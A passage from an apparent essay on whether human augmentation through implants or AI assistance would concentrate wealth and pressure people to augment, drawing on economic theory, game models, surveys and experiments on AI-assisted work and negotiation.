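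The loop needs returns on augmentation that don't diminish. Suppose a woman has 100 times as much money as her neighbour, and both spend the same fraction of it on augmentation. If her augmentation earns her 100 times as much as his earns him, both fortunes grow at the same percentage rate and she stays 100 times richer. If it earns her only ten times as much, her fortune grows at a tenth of the rate of his, and the ratio between them shrinks. The ratio grows only if her augmentation earns her more than 100 times as much. Constant returns are therefore enough to keep augmented people ahead of those who buy no augmentation, but the richest augmented people pull further ahead of the others only if returns increase.

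Nobody has measured the returns to a larger brain. AI gives some indirect evidence, which mostly suggests diminishing returns. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites work showing that, over much of the range, scores on AI tests rise with the logarithm of the computing used to answer, so each tenfold increase in computing produces roughly the same gain. The research institute Epoch AI reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The best score on the institute's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since late 2024. But diminishing returns in test scores could go together with increasing returns in income, because a small difference in ability is worth a great deal where the better of two trading programs makes nearly all the profit.

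The loop also requires people to reinvest their gains, and it requires that rivals can't copy whatever produced them.

### Saving and accurate beliefs

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have developed a body of theory about the requirement to reinvest. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) starts with a simple market. In each period one of two events happens, A or B, and traders can buy assets that pay out in one event or the other. Every trader spends a fixed fraction of her wealth and invests the rest, dividing it between the assets according to how likely she thinks each event is.

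Suppose that A really happens 60% of the time. Ann believes this, while Ben thinks the chance is 50%. Each time A happens, the ratio of Ann's wealth to Ben's rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When B happens it falls by a factor of 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. On average the logarithm of the ratio grows by

0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.02

per period. If a period is a year, Ann's more accurate belief gives her a growth advantage of 2 points, and if she started with 1% of their joint wealth she would typically need about 230 years to reach half.

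Saving matters in the same way. Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln(β) − I

where β is the weight the trader gives to the next period relative to this one, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. In the simple market, β is also the fraction of wealth saved. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market almost certainly vanishes, which means that the trader's consumption falls towards zero. If Ann saves 95% of her wealth each year and Ben saves 98%, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. Ann is right about the world and Ben is wrong, but in the long run Ben ends up with everything.

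Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove the result for a much wider class of economies. If markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, then who survives is "determined entirely by discount factors and beliefs" (a discount factor is the β above), not by earning power. A surgeon whose implant doubled her salary would still fall behind a frugal clerk in the long run if she spent it all and the clerk kept investing.

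Augmentation could make people's beliefs more accurate by improving their forecasts, and it could give them more reason to save if they expected to live for centuries. But prices partly reveal what better forecasters know. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, explain that if prices fully reveal what the best-informed traders know, superior information gives its owner no advantage. They also cite a model in which informed traders have to pay for their information and uninformed traders remain in the market. Augmentation costs money too, so a forecaster with an implant would have to earn back its price before her better forecasts put her ahead.

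*Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (Blume and Easley, 2010) lists conditions under which markets can fail to select for accurate beliefs. One is that total consumption grows too quickly, and many people expect advanced machines to bring very fast growth. Another is that markets are incomplete, as real ones are. Irrationally optimistic investors can then push asset prices so high that investors with accurate beliefs sensibly save less, and so lose out in the long run. Inefficient firms can also sometimes drive out efficient ones.

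Ability alone therefore doesn't decide who accumulates wealth, which undermines the claim that the most augmented must win. But markets can still concentrate wealth among people who are merely thrifty or optimistic, so the worry about concentration largely remains.

### How quickly rivals catch up

The economist Armen Alchian, whom Blume and Easley quote, compared competition to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if they all loaf. An augmentation that everyone has puts nobody ahead, so the argument from competition holds only if the leader has an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy. AI software is the best test case because it's the form of augmentation already in wide use, and researchers track its price closely.

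The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast. Epoch AI found in an earlier analysis that it was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a lower rate, a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes) that each model used on a test by the price per token, then tracked the models that offered the best performance for the money. Token prices alone would understate the cost of using recent models, which often write at great length before they answer.

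Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates a similar rate of price decline, "very roughly" a factor of 5 to 10 a year. In its example, which uses the fastest rate, if the first AI able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model did the job for $50,000, the same job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. A firm that could afford the first price would be ahead of its poorer rivals for only a year or two.

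*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports a much slower decline. Its index, which adjusts the listed price per token for the capability of the models on sale, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and didn't fall at all in the last six months of that period. At 40% a year, a price takes about four and a half years to fall to a tenth of its starting level, compared with 12 to 17 months at the faster rates. Zhu's data don't establish any decline in the price of a completed task, but they cover too few of the cheapest models to rule out the large fall that others have reported.

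The estimates differ partly because Zhu follows the whole market, whereas Gundlach and colleagues follow the best bargains. The best bargains matter more to a rival trying to catch up, who needs only one cheap substitute. But both estimates depend on test scores, which Zhu found to be less reliable than they look. When he removed six tests that may have leaked into models' training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated fall in prices shrank substantially under two of his three statistical methods. Epoch AI adds that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do disproportionately well on tests and seem to fail more easily elsewhere. A rival's cheap substitute might therefore match the expensive original on tests but perform worse at work.

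Open-weight models offer another measure of diffusion. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without permission. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the institute's findings, gives longer lags of 6 to 7 months for hacking and related skills and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. It also includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the leading systems within a year.

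The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for. It concluded that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Even so, eight months is a short lead compared with the 46 years in the example.

A short lead can also recur indefinitely, because the leaders move on to the next system while everyone else catches up with the last one. Suppose AI doubles its users' income every year and everyone else gets each system four months after the leaders. The leaders then always earn about 26% more. This advantage lasts but doesn't compound, so by itself it doesn't provide the growth advantage in the formula. For that, the leaders would have to use each four-month lead to obtain something rivals couldn't copy afterwards, such as a patent, a piece of land or the unclaimed resources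 that Bostrom worries about.

### When the newest systems stay out of reach

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading AI models on their tests was rising by 3 to 18 times a year, even as the price of any fixed level of performance fell. The models were larger and did more reasoning for each answer. On one set of difficult science questions, about half the measured progress was associated with higher spending. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on a set of puzzles. Someone who can pay such prices gets better answers at any given time than people who can't, including when a contract or an investment is at stake.

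Closed models also held most of the top end of performance in their data, while open ones offered the best value at low and middle prices. A lag of only a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

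Some systems aren't for sale. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 list Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased. A company that kept its best system to itself could use it to improve its products or build the next system, and rivals would find it hard to copy something they had never used.

Having more AI may give a more lasting advantage than having better AI. When AI is cheap, a student and a billionaire can use the same model, but the billionaire can run thousands of copies. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by only 49% a year since 2023, much more slowly than the price of a given capability has fallen by Gundlach and colleagues' estimates. Owning many chips is therefore harder to imitate than knowing how to use one clever program. How much the extra copies help again depends on whether returns diminish. A lawyer with one case has little use for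 a thousand AI assistants, but an investor who can search a thousand markets at once might use them all.

The evidence as a whole supports Hibbard's loop better for ownership of computing power than for access to a particular AI system. A very large investment in chips is harder for rivals to match than a given AI capability, which they can usually match within a year or so.

### Implants

The software and surgical parts of an implant would probably spread at different speeds. The software that decodes brain signals, or an AI model that the user reaches through the implant, could become cheap as quickly as other AI. The device has to go through trials and approval, and a surgeon has to put it in. Operations don't become five times cheaper every year, and neurosurgeons can't be copied like software. As long as surgery limits supply, implants would follow the slower pattern of the newest AI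 systems, staying restricted and expensive, and their early users could keep a lead for many years.

Surgery would slow the early users too, because a person with an implant might need another operation to get better hardware, while software users can switch to a better model in an afternoon. Someone who waited five years could then gain the advantage by starting with a better device than the early users had. Wealthy early users could pay for repeated operations, but each one would still carry medical risk.

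Suppose the first users nevertheless had a ten-year lead, starting with 1% of all wealth. If implants made their wealth grow 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, they would hold 2.7% after those ten years. With a 50-point advantage, they would hold 60%. Slow diffusion therefore leads to dominance within a decade only if implants are extraordinarily productive. Implants would add even less to growth if people could get most of the same benefit from AI on an ordinary screen, which spreads much faster.

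## Why people may feel forced to augment

A lead of a few months is too short to make anyone dominant, but it can decide who wins a contract or keeps a job. People who would rather not augment themselves may therefore feel pressure to do so long before augmented people own most of a society's wealth. This complicates the first step of the argument from competition, that it is permissible for people to augment themselves, because one person's decision to augment can leave another less free to refuse.

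### Positional goods

The pressure to augment comes from competition for things that not everyone can have, which the economist Fred Hirsch called "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). The book's publisher, Routledge, gives a Rembrandt and an elite private education as examples of goods whose scarcity technological progress can't relieve. By contrast, factories can make enough flushing toilets for everyone, and a toilet works just as well when the neighbours have one too.

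The economist Robert Frank defines a positional good slightly differently in *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?* (2008), as one whose value to its owner depends strongly on how it compares with others of its kind. If some job candidates wear expensive tailored suits, everyone else's suit looks worse by comparison. Frank calls this side effect a positional externality. People care more about their rank in some things than in others, and *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) argues that this leads to arms races in spending on the things where rank matters most.

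A factory could make memory implants for everyone, so the implants needn't be scarce in Hirsch's sense. But no technology can give everyone an above-average memory or make every applicant the best candidate for the same job. An implant is a positional good in Frank's sense to the extent that people want it in order to outdo others.

Most augmentations would be only partly positional. In *Enhancement and Equality* (2012), the philosopher Greg Bognar contrasts height with resistance to disease. Taller people earn more than average, but only because other people are shorter, whereas resistance to disease is valuable however many people have it. Bognar is writing about genetic enhancement, but the contrast applies to any method. Memory falls in between. Perfect recall would help someone learn Greek however good other people's memories were, but would help them win one of ten places at a medical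 school only if the other applicants' memories were worse.

### Force, incentives and indirect coercion

Suppose Clara is a translator who doesn't want an implant. If someone put one in against her will, that would be force. If her employer threatened to fire her unless she had the operation, that would be direct coercion. If her employer offered her a bonus for having it and otherwise left her job and pay unchanged, that would be an ordinary incentive.

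People can be indirectly coerced into augmenting without anyone ordering or threatening them. Suppose Clara is a translator without an implant, and so many other translators get implants that clients no longer pay a living wage for unaided work. She then has no acceptable way to keep refusing. Her rivals' implants have made her worse off, unlike a bonus for getting an implant, which she could turn down and be no worse off than before.

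That difference alone isn't enough to show coercion, because all successful competition leaves somebody worse off. A baker who loses customers to a better baker hasn't been coerced. Clara's case is more serious because she may lose her livelihood, and the only way to keep it is brain surgery. But the severity of a loss and the burden of avoiding it are both matters of degree, so there is no sharp line between indirect coercion and ordinary competition.

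Clara's options are the same as if someone had threatened her, even though nobody intends to put pressure on her. The objection that coercion requires a coercer is reasonable as a point about blame, since the other translators have done nothing wrong individually. The lack of a culprit may be one reason why, as RAND found, coercion in competitive settings doesn't fit neatly into any current regulatory framework.

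Clara loses income, so the objection that people who fall behind suffer only envy does not fit her case. Her loss is the kind of tangible cost Frank has in mind in *Are Positional Externalities Different?*. He applies John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and argues that many positional externalities meet this test because they impose large economic costs on people who are poorly equipped to avoid them. *Assume the Positional*, a critical comment on Frank's work, accepts that positional scarcity is real but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action. Whether the competition Clara faces is also wasteful depends on what the augmentation does besides improve a person's relative position.

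### The augmentation game

A game shows how people can all choose to augment and end up worse off than if no one had. Clara and David compete for a prize worth 10. The more augmented of the two wins it, and they split it if they are equal. Augmentation costs 3. Clara's result comes first in each cell.

| | David refuses | David augments |
|---|---|---|
| **Clara refuses** | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| **Clara augments** | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

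If David refuses, Clara gets 7 by augmenting and 5 by refusing. If he augments, she gets 2 by augmenting and 0 by refusing. Whatever he does, she does better by augmenting, and the same is true of him. So both augment and get 2 each, although they would have gotten 5 each if both had refused.

Economists call this structure a Prisoner's Dilemma. Bognar applies it to parents who can pay for a treatment that makes their children taller. Once other parents use the treatment, a family that stops would leave its child at a disadvantage, so parents who first paid to get their child ahead have to keep paying to stop the child from falling behind. He adds that this competition harms the poor more than the rich even if everyone pays the same, because the poor have more urgent uses for the money.

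The larger the prize, the more people will waste competing for it. Augmenting is worthwhile for Clara and David as long as it costs each of them less than half the prize. If the prize is 10, each would pay up to 5 for a device that only changes their rank, and if it is 100, up to 50.

Now suppose that augmentation also gives its user a benefit b that doesn't depend on rank, such as the pleasure of a better memory. If Clara and David both augment, each gets 2 + b. This is more than the 5 each would get if neither augmented, as long as b is greater than 3, the cost of augmenting. They still compete, but the trap disappears because augmentation leaves both better off.

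Some people can lose from augmentation even when it is worthwhile for most. Suppose that b is 4, but Clara dreads surgery so much that augmenting reduces her payoff by 8, while it still reduces David's by 3. If both augment, he ends with 6 and she ends with 1. She augments because refusing would leave her with nothing, but she would have had 5 if neither had augmented.

In the game so far, the downside of augmentation is small enough that both people accept it. Bognar's second model covers augmentation that harms society when it becomes widespread, for example by eroding solidarity. With his numbers multiplied by ten to match the game above, two people who refuse get 5 each. If only one augments, that person gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both augment, each gets 5 × (1 − c), where c is the harm to society. When c is between 0 and 1, they are in the same trap as before. When c is greater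 than 1, both get less than zero if both augment, so each would rather refuse if the other augments.

Some people then have to go without augmentation. In a large population whose members meet in pairs, the share who augment is 1/c, where c is the social cost, so it falls from half when c is 2 to a quarter when c is 4. Bognar expects this augmented elite to be people who already have more power and money, because they can better bear the risk. In this model, people refuse augmentation to avoid a contest that is too risky for them, not because of their own preferences.

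### Obsolescence

The game ends after one round, but real augmentations would keep improving. In *Yesterday's Child*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2019) considers what would happen if parents could edit their children's genes and the available edits got better every year. Children conceived in 2035 would have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030. Nobody could upgrade later, because the editing must be done in the embryo. Employers would compete for each group of young adults for a few years, then prefer the next group. People without any enhancement would also become obsolete, even if few families used the technology.

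Machines are often easier to replace than genes. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, accepts that the owner of a powered exoskeleton could buy a better one, but gives several reasons why neural implants might be harder to replace. Some might work only if implanted in early childhood, when the brain is highly adaptable, which is why doctors try to give deaf children cochlear implants early. Surgery can also leave scars or remove tissue that the next device would need. And the newest devices might always be so expensive that many people could afford them only once. Giving everyone free implants wouldn't prevent people from being left with outdated ones unless the state replaced them every few years.

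Sparrow assumes that enhancements would improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so a device would seem clumsy after five years and embarrassingly old after ten. He estimates that people are now at their peak relative to others for perhaps 20 to 30 years. In what he calls an "enhanced rat race", that peak would shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, when they would have to work furiously to prepare for a long decline. Some could end up worse off than if they had never had an implant. A child who never learned to read because her implant connected her directly to the internet would be in serious trouble when the manufacturer went out of business.

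People can be in this race without caring about rank. A woman might get an implant only because she wanted a better memory, and still lose her job to someone with a newer model. Even a large benefit from the implant therefore doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because she also has to count the years in which she falls behind. Sparrow concludes that it can be rational both to adopt such an enhancement if it is available and to prefer that nobody could have it.

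Sparrow's argument depends heavily on the speed of progress. Bioethics Today's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, a reply to the 2019 paper, objects that rapid progress in gene editing is speculation. Sparrow largely agrees, and assumes rapid progress only for the sake of argument. He also grants that people might willingly accept falling behind if they had three or four good decades first. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, thinks advocates of enhancement need to address the problem, but points out that Sparrow doesn't present it as a complete case against enhancement.

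Sparrow's argument is strongest against implants that surgeons can't safely remove and replace, but he doubts that people would accept these, especially if a portable device could do much the same job. The argument is weak against AI software, which users can update without surgery. Users' skills may become outdated, but people can retrain.

If augmentations quickly became obsolete, long-term dominance would also be less likely. Unless leaders turned a brief lead into a lasting advantage, the race could put everyone under pressure without giving anyone permanent control.

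### How augmentation could benefit other people

In *Enhancement and the Ethics of Development* (2008), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that the enhancements most likely to spread are those that make people more productive. He compares them to education, which governments support because it benefits others as well as the student. He rejects the view that enhancement is mainly a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss. If he is right, society could lose a lot by going without enhancement.

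Productive people can also make one another more productive. This is a network effect, meaning that something becomes more valuable as more people have it. In *Cognitive Enhancement and Network Effects* (2020), the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly and the economist Garett Jones extend this idea to intelligence. They defend genetic selection, but their argument would also apply to a machine that raised intelligence in the same way.

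Part of their evidence comes from experiments with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players decide again and again whether to cooperate. In each of four experiments, pairs with a higher average IQ cooperated more, and the result was statistically significant in three. In the most recent one, researchers tested students' IQs and later paired those with similar scores without telling them. Pairs with above-average scores were much more likely to reach full cooperation. Anomaly and Jones think that the cleverer people, who weren't generally nicer, were better at seeing how cooperation would benefit them later.

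Anomaly and Jones also describe benefits outside the laboratory. People with higher IQs tend to save more, which gives banks more to lend to their neighbours, and to know more about government when they vote. They count greater support for free markets as a benefit too, though people with different politics may disagree. Quartz's *Having smart neighbors could mean a higher income for you* reports Jones's finding that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% more income per person within a country, but 6% more across countries. Jones takes this as a sign that clever people benefit those around them.

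These are correlations, and causation may run partly the other way, since rich countries can pay for the schools and health care that help children do well on tests. They also concern differences that arise without augmentation. An implant that sped up recall might not make anyone more patient or better informed about politics.

The experiments also compared only pairs of similar people, so they don't show that an unaugmented person would do well when paired with someone far more capable. Anomaly and Jones cite the economist Michael Kremer's theory that putting the best workers together is especially important in complex industries, where one mistake can ruin an entire product. If so, augmented people might prefer to work with one another. Sparrow makes a similar point with a game of bridge, which adults can't enjoy if one of the players is a small child.

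The augmentation game can also include benefits to others. Suppose each person's augmentation costs 3 and gives the other person a benefit e, and that the private benefit b is zero for simplicity. If both refuse, each gets 5. If both augment, each gets 2 + e, which is better when e exceeds 3. But if only David augments, Clara gets e, so she is worse off than if both had refused unless e is at least 5. When e is 4, for example, each ends with 6 if both augment, but Clara falls from 5 to 4 if she alone refuses. Augmentation can therefore make people better off on the whole, as the optimists claim, while leaving those who refuse worse off.

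Competition can even be useful in this version. Without the prize, Clara would give up 3 for a benefit that went entirely to David, so she wouldn't augment, and neither would he. When e is 4, each would miss a net gain of 1. The prize gives each a selfish reason to do what helps the other. In *Economic Growth. Part II. Irreducible Inequality*, the economist John Nye similarly thinks that competition for positional goods helps to spread the benefits of economic growth.

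Sparrow replies to Buchanan that obsolescence can weaken network effects. People with different generations of implants may be unable to use them together, just as old software can't open new files. A manufacturer may also stop supporting an old device once most people have upgraded, so other people's upgrades can leave those who still use it worse off. But Sparrow acknowledges that the overall effect is hard to predict and that network effects could leave even people with obsolete enhancements materially better off.

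Bognar regards it as an empirical question whether augmentation's benefits to others would outweigh its positional losses, and thinks nobody can settle it before knowing the technology. The answer probably also depends on the occupation. If two opposing lawyers both get implants, their clients may pay more for the same chance of winning. Two doctors with implants would still compete for the same post, but their patients may get better diagnoses. Estimates for particular occupations are therefore more useful than general claims that augmentation is an arms race or that it benefits everyone. Anomaly and Jones concede that declining enhancement would become a greater disadvantage as more parents enhanced their children, and that enhancement might become positional beyond some threshold.

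### What Americans expect

Pressure on healthy people to get a brain implant is still hypothetical, but researchers have surveyed whether people expect it. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) found that 60% of Americans thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if such chips became widespread, while 38% thought most people would not. Pew's *Computer chips in human brains* says the survey took place in autumn 2021 and concerned chips that might let people "far more quickly and accurately process information".

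When asked whether they would want such a chip themselves, 78% said no and 20% said yes. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% must have not wanted a chip themselves but expected most people to feel pressure to have one. Indirect coercion would matter most for this group.

The 78% is a poor guide to how many people would actually refuse. In the augmentation game, Clara doesn't want a world with augmentation either, but she augments because David might. A survey could test for this pressure by asking people whether they would get a chip if most of their colleagues had one, and whether they would prefer that nobody could get one.

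Respondents to the same survey expected some of the benefits that Buchanan describes. 62% thought that widespread use of the chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, and 59% expected more innovation and problem-solving. But 57% thought it would widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes, while 10% thought it would narrow it. Widespread use was a bad idea for society according to 56%, and a good idea according to 13%, while 31% weren't sure. 59% said the chips would be more acceptable if users could turn their effects on and off, and 53% said the same of chips that didn't require surgery.

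The 60% figure measures an expectation, and a fairly uninformed one, because only 5% of respondents had heard a lot about the idea. "Pressure" could also mean anything from advertising to losing a job. An earlier Pew Research Center survey, from 2016, found that about two-thirds of Americans wouldn't want a brain chip, but it described the chips differently, so the two surveys don't establish that opposition has grown.

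Workers can come under pressure to use AI software, which requires no implant. An employer might order staff to use it, or clients might lower their price per page until a freelance translator can't earn a living without it. Surveys about employers' rules would detect the orders but not the indirect coercion of falling prices. To measure that, researchers would also need to ask self-employed people why they adopted the software and what would have happened to their income if they hadn't.

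### Refusing at the cost of a livelihood

A right to refuse augmentation can mean that nobody may impose it. In this sense, Clara keeps her right even if she can no longer find work as a translator. She can still look for other work with her brain unaltered, which someone who received an implant by force cannot do. According to Pew, some American states have already banned employers from requiring implants, but an employer who obeyed such a law could still hire whoever worked fastest.

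The right can also mean that Clara can refuse and still have an acceptable life. That depends on how widely employers expect augmentation. If they expect implants only of pilots and financial traders, people who refuse can do other work, just as people afraid of heights can avoid roofing. If almost every employer expects them, someone without savings may have no acceptable alternative. A landlord could refuse much more easily, since his tenants would pay the same rent either way. So the people freest to refuse would often be those who could most easily afford to augment.

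In the augmentation game, refusal becomes a real option if less depends on winning. Suppose the winner must give 3 of the 10 to the loser, and augmentation has no benefits apart from rank. If David augments and Clara refuses, she gets 3, better than the 2 she would get by also augmenting. David gets 4, less than the 5 he would get by also refusing. Both therefore refuse and get 5 each. Any transfer greater than 2 has the same effect.

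But the same transfer would discourage augmentation that helps other people. If each person's augmentation gives the other a benefit of 4, they would be better off if both augmented, with 6 each. With a transfer of 3, each does better by refusing, no matter what the other does, so both refuse and end with 5 each. Making it easier to refuse can therefore prevent useful races as well as wasteful ones, depending on how much of the benefit goes to people other than the winner.

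## What experiments show about people assisted by machines

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools. The dismissals do not show whether those engineers also gave up a real advantage in their work, which matters because the argument from competition assumes that augmentation helps people get ahead. No implant on the market takes healthy people beyond normal abilities, so for now researchers can test this assumption only on people who use AI software.

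For the winners to be augmented people and not merely owners of machines, a person working with AI has to outperform both a person without it and the AI alone.

### Who gains most from AI assistance

In the best-known study of AI at work, the weakest workers gained most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used data on 5,172 customer-support agents who got an AI assistant at different times, which allowed a comparison with agents who were still waiting. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents became both faster and better. The best agents gained a little speed and lost a little quality. (The 34% gain that people often quote for novices comes from an earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), which had 5,179 agents and an average gain of 14%.)

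The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful agents, so it gave novices the habits of their best colleagues, who had little to learn from a machine that imitated them. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI disrupted the work of top performers. It also found that the conversations improved but the rate at which problems got solved did not.

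A more recent experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found the same levelling outside firms. In it, 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 worked on a business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without. Without AI, the more educated participants outperformed the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations, so the average person in the more educated group did better than roughly 71% of the less educated group. With AI, the gap fell to 0.139 standard deviations, and that share fell to about 56%. Part of the remaining gap arose because better-educated people used the tool somewhat more effectively.

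*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some were randomly assigned an AI mentor they could ask for advice over WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. Over the next two months, the mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue and profits. But owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with it, while those above the median did about 15% better. The evidence for the gain (p = 0.07) is weaker than the evidence for the loss, but the difference between the two effects is statistically significant.

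The draft attributed this to struggling owners asking about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes it to the two groups choosing to act on different parts of the advice, since they asked similar questions and got similar answers. The mentor ran on GPT-4, a model from March 2023, so the percentages are out of date. The explanation may still apply, because even with an excellent adviser, the owner has to decide which suggestion suits a milk shop on a particular street.

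*Verified, not generated* (2026) reconciles the two kinds of result as follows. AI narrowed the gap where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or did tasks at which it was reliably good. It widened the gap, or did harm, where users had to judge what to accept. The clearest example is a study of management consultants, in which AI made their performance more equal on tasks the model could do well, but made them less likely to reach the right answer on a task beyond its abilities.

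Judgement about AI may be an ability in its own right, and people who are good at it aren't necessarily the people who were ahead before. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had participants teach themselves a technical subject with either AI or traditional resources. Skill at getting useful answers out of AI, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little or did worse than they would have without AI. Giving participants maps of the concepts they had to learn made the results less unequal, so the design of the work matters as well as the person.

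AI can also widen the gap between skilled and less skilled workers by leaving them with the harder work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a telemarketing trial in which AI handled the first contact and filtered out uninterested customers, so human agents had only the harder conversations. Skilled agents thrived on these, while less skilled agents became slower and more stressed.

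The levelling results concern differences among people who all have the AI, so they offer less reassurance about the argument from competition than they seem to. A tool that makes poor support agents decent puts a poor agent who refuses it at a disadvantage, while someone with a large natural lead can refuse it for longer without falling behind. AI assistance could therefore bring its users closer together while moving all of them away from everyone else.

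### Agents that bargain for their users

People can get ahead through negotiation as well as productivity. If better AI helps someone negotiate a better price, the gain comes directly at the other party's expense.

The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees let the company's Claude AI models trade their belongings for a week. Each agent had $100 to spend and relied on a short interview with the employee it represented. Nobody could intervene once the bargaining began. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

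The stronger model, Opus, earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market where the average price was about $20. Opus once got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so having the better model mattered more than giving that instruction.

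Participants who got worse terms mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and of Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. This matters because rivals usually correct a disadvantage only after they notice it. But this was a company's pilot study of its own products on its own staff, and goods changed hands only in one of the all-Opus runs. Participants, however, didn't know in advance which run would count.

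Results from simulations are more mixed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which tested models that are now old, found that larger models in the same family got better deals as both buyers and sellers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where 18 models ran a simulated business for a year, the best negotiator kept 81% of the available bargaining range and the worst kept 60%. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the supplier's behavior.

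*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that the more capable GPT-5.2, as a buyer, struck "fairer" deals than smaller models did, leaving more of the gains to the seller. This exception may become more important. The study's explanation is that models pick up tendencies in training and don't simply pursue the largest share for their user. A developer could remove such a tendency, and customers who wanted a larger share would have reason to ask for that. Until then, paying for a more capable agent doesn't guarantee a better price.

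### From more output to an advantage

Software development has the best long-term data on what happens after people adopt AI. A study by He and colleagues examined a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues accept into the shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

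Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but some of this rise had nothing to do with any individual's use of AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier selves and with colleagues in the same month, their main estimate was a 46% increase. Two other statistical methods gave increases of less than 20%, one weakly significant and the other not significant. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that builds up over time, but nobody assigned the tools at random, so its size remains uncertain.

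The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request nearly doubled in size. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. A widely cited trial published in 2025 found that experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI. It tested an earlier generation of tools, and at this company AI's share of the work rose most steeply after the release of a much stronger model in November 2025.

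Some details resemble the compounding that the argument predicts. Developers' output rose by only about 12% when they adopted AI, but it kept growing with use and, in one analysis, had nearly doubled after nine months. The earliest adopters had been far more productive than their colleagues even before they had the tools. The gap between the heaviest users and the rest widened, although this may be because productive people use AI more. But engineers at different levels of seniority gained about equally, and managers, who had previously written little code, gained most.

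The advantage was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one of the tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company paid for this and set no limit, but a freelancer would have had to pay more than $10,000 a year at the April rate.

These results do not show that the extra code was useful. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers and measured software releases and app use as well as the amount of code written. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more commits (the small bundles of changes that programmers save as they go) and worked on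 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the supply of new apps generally rose, but total use of new apps did not.

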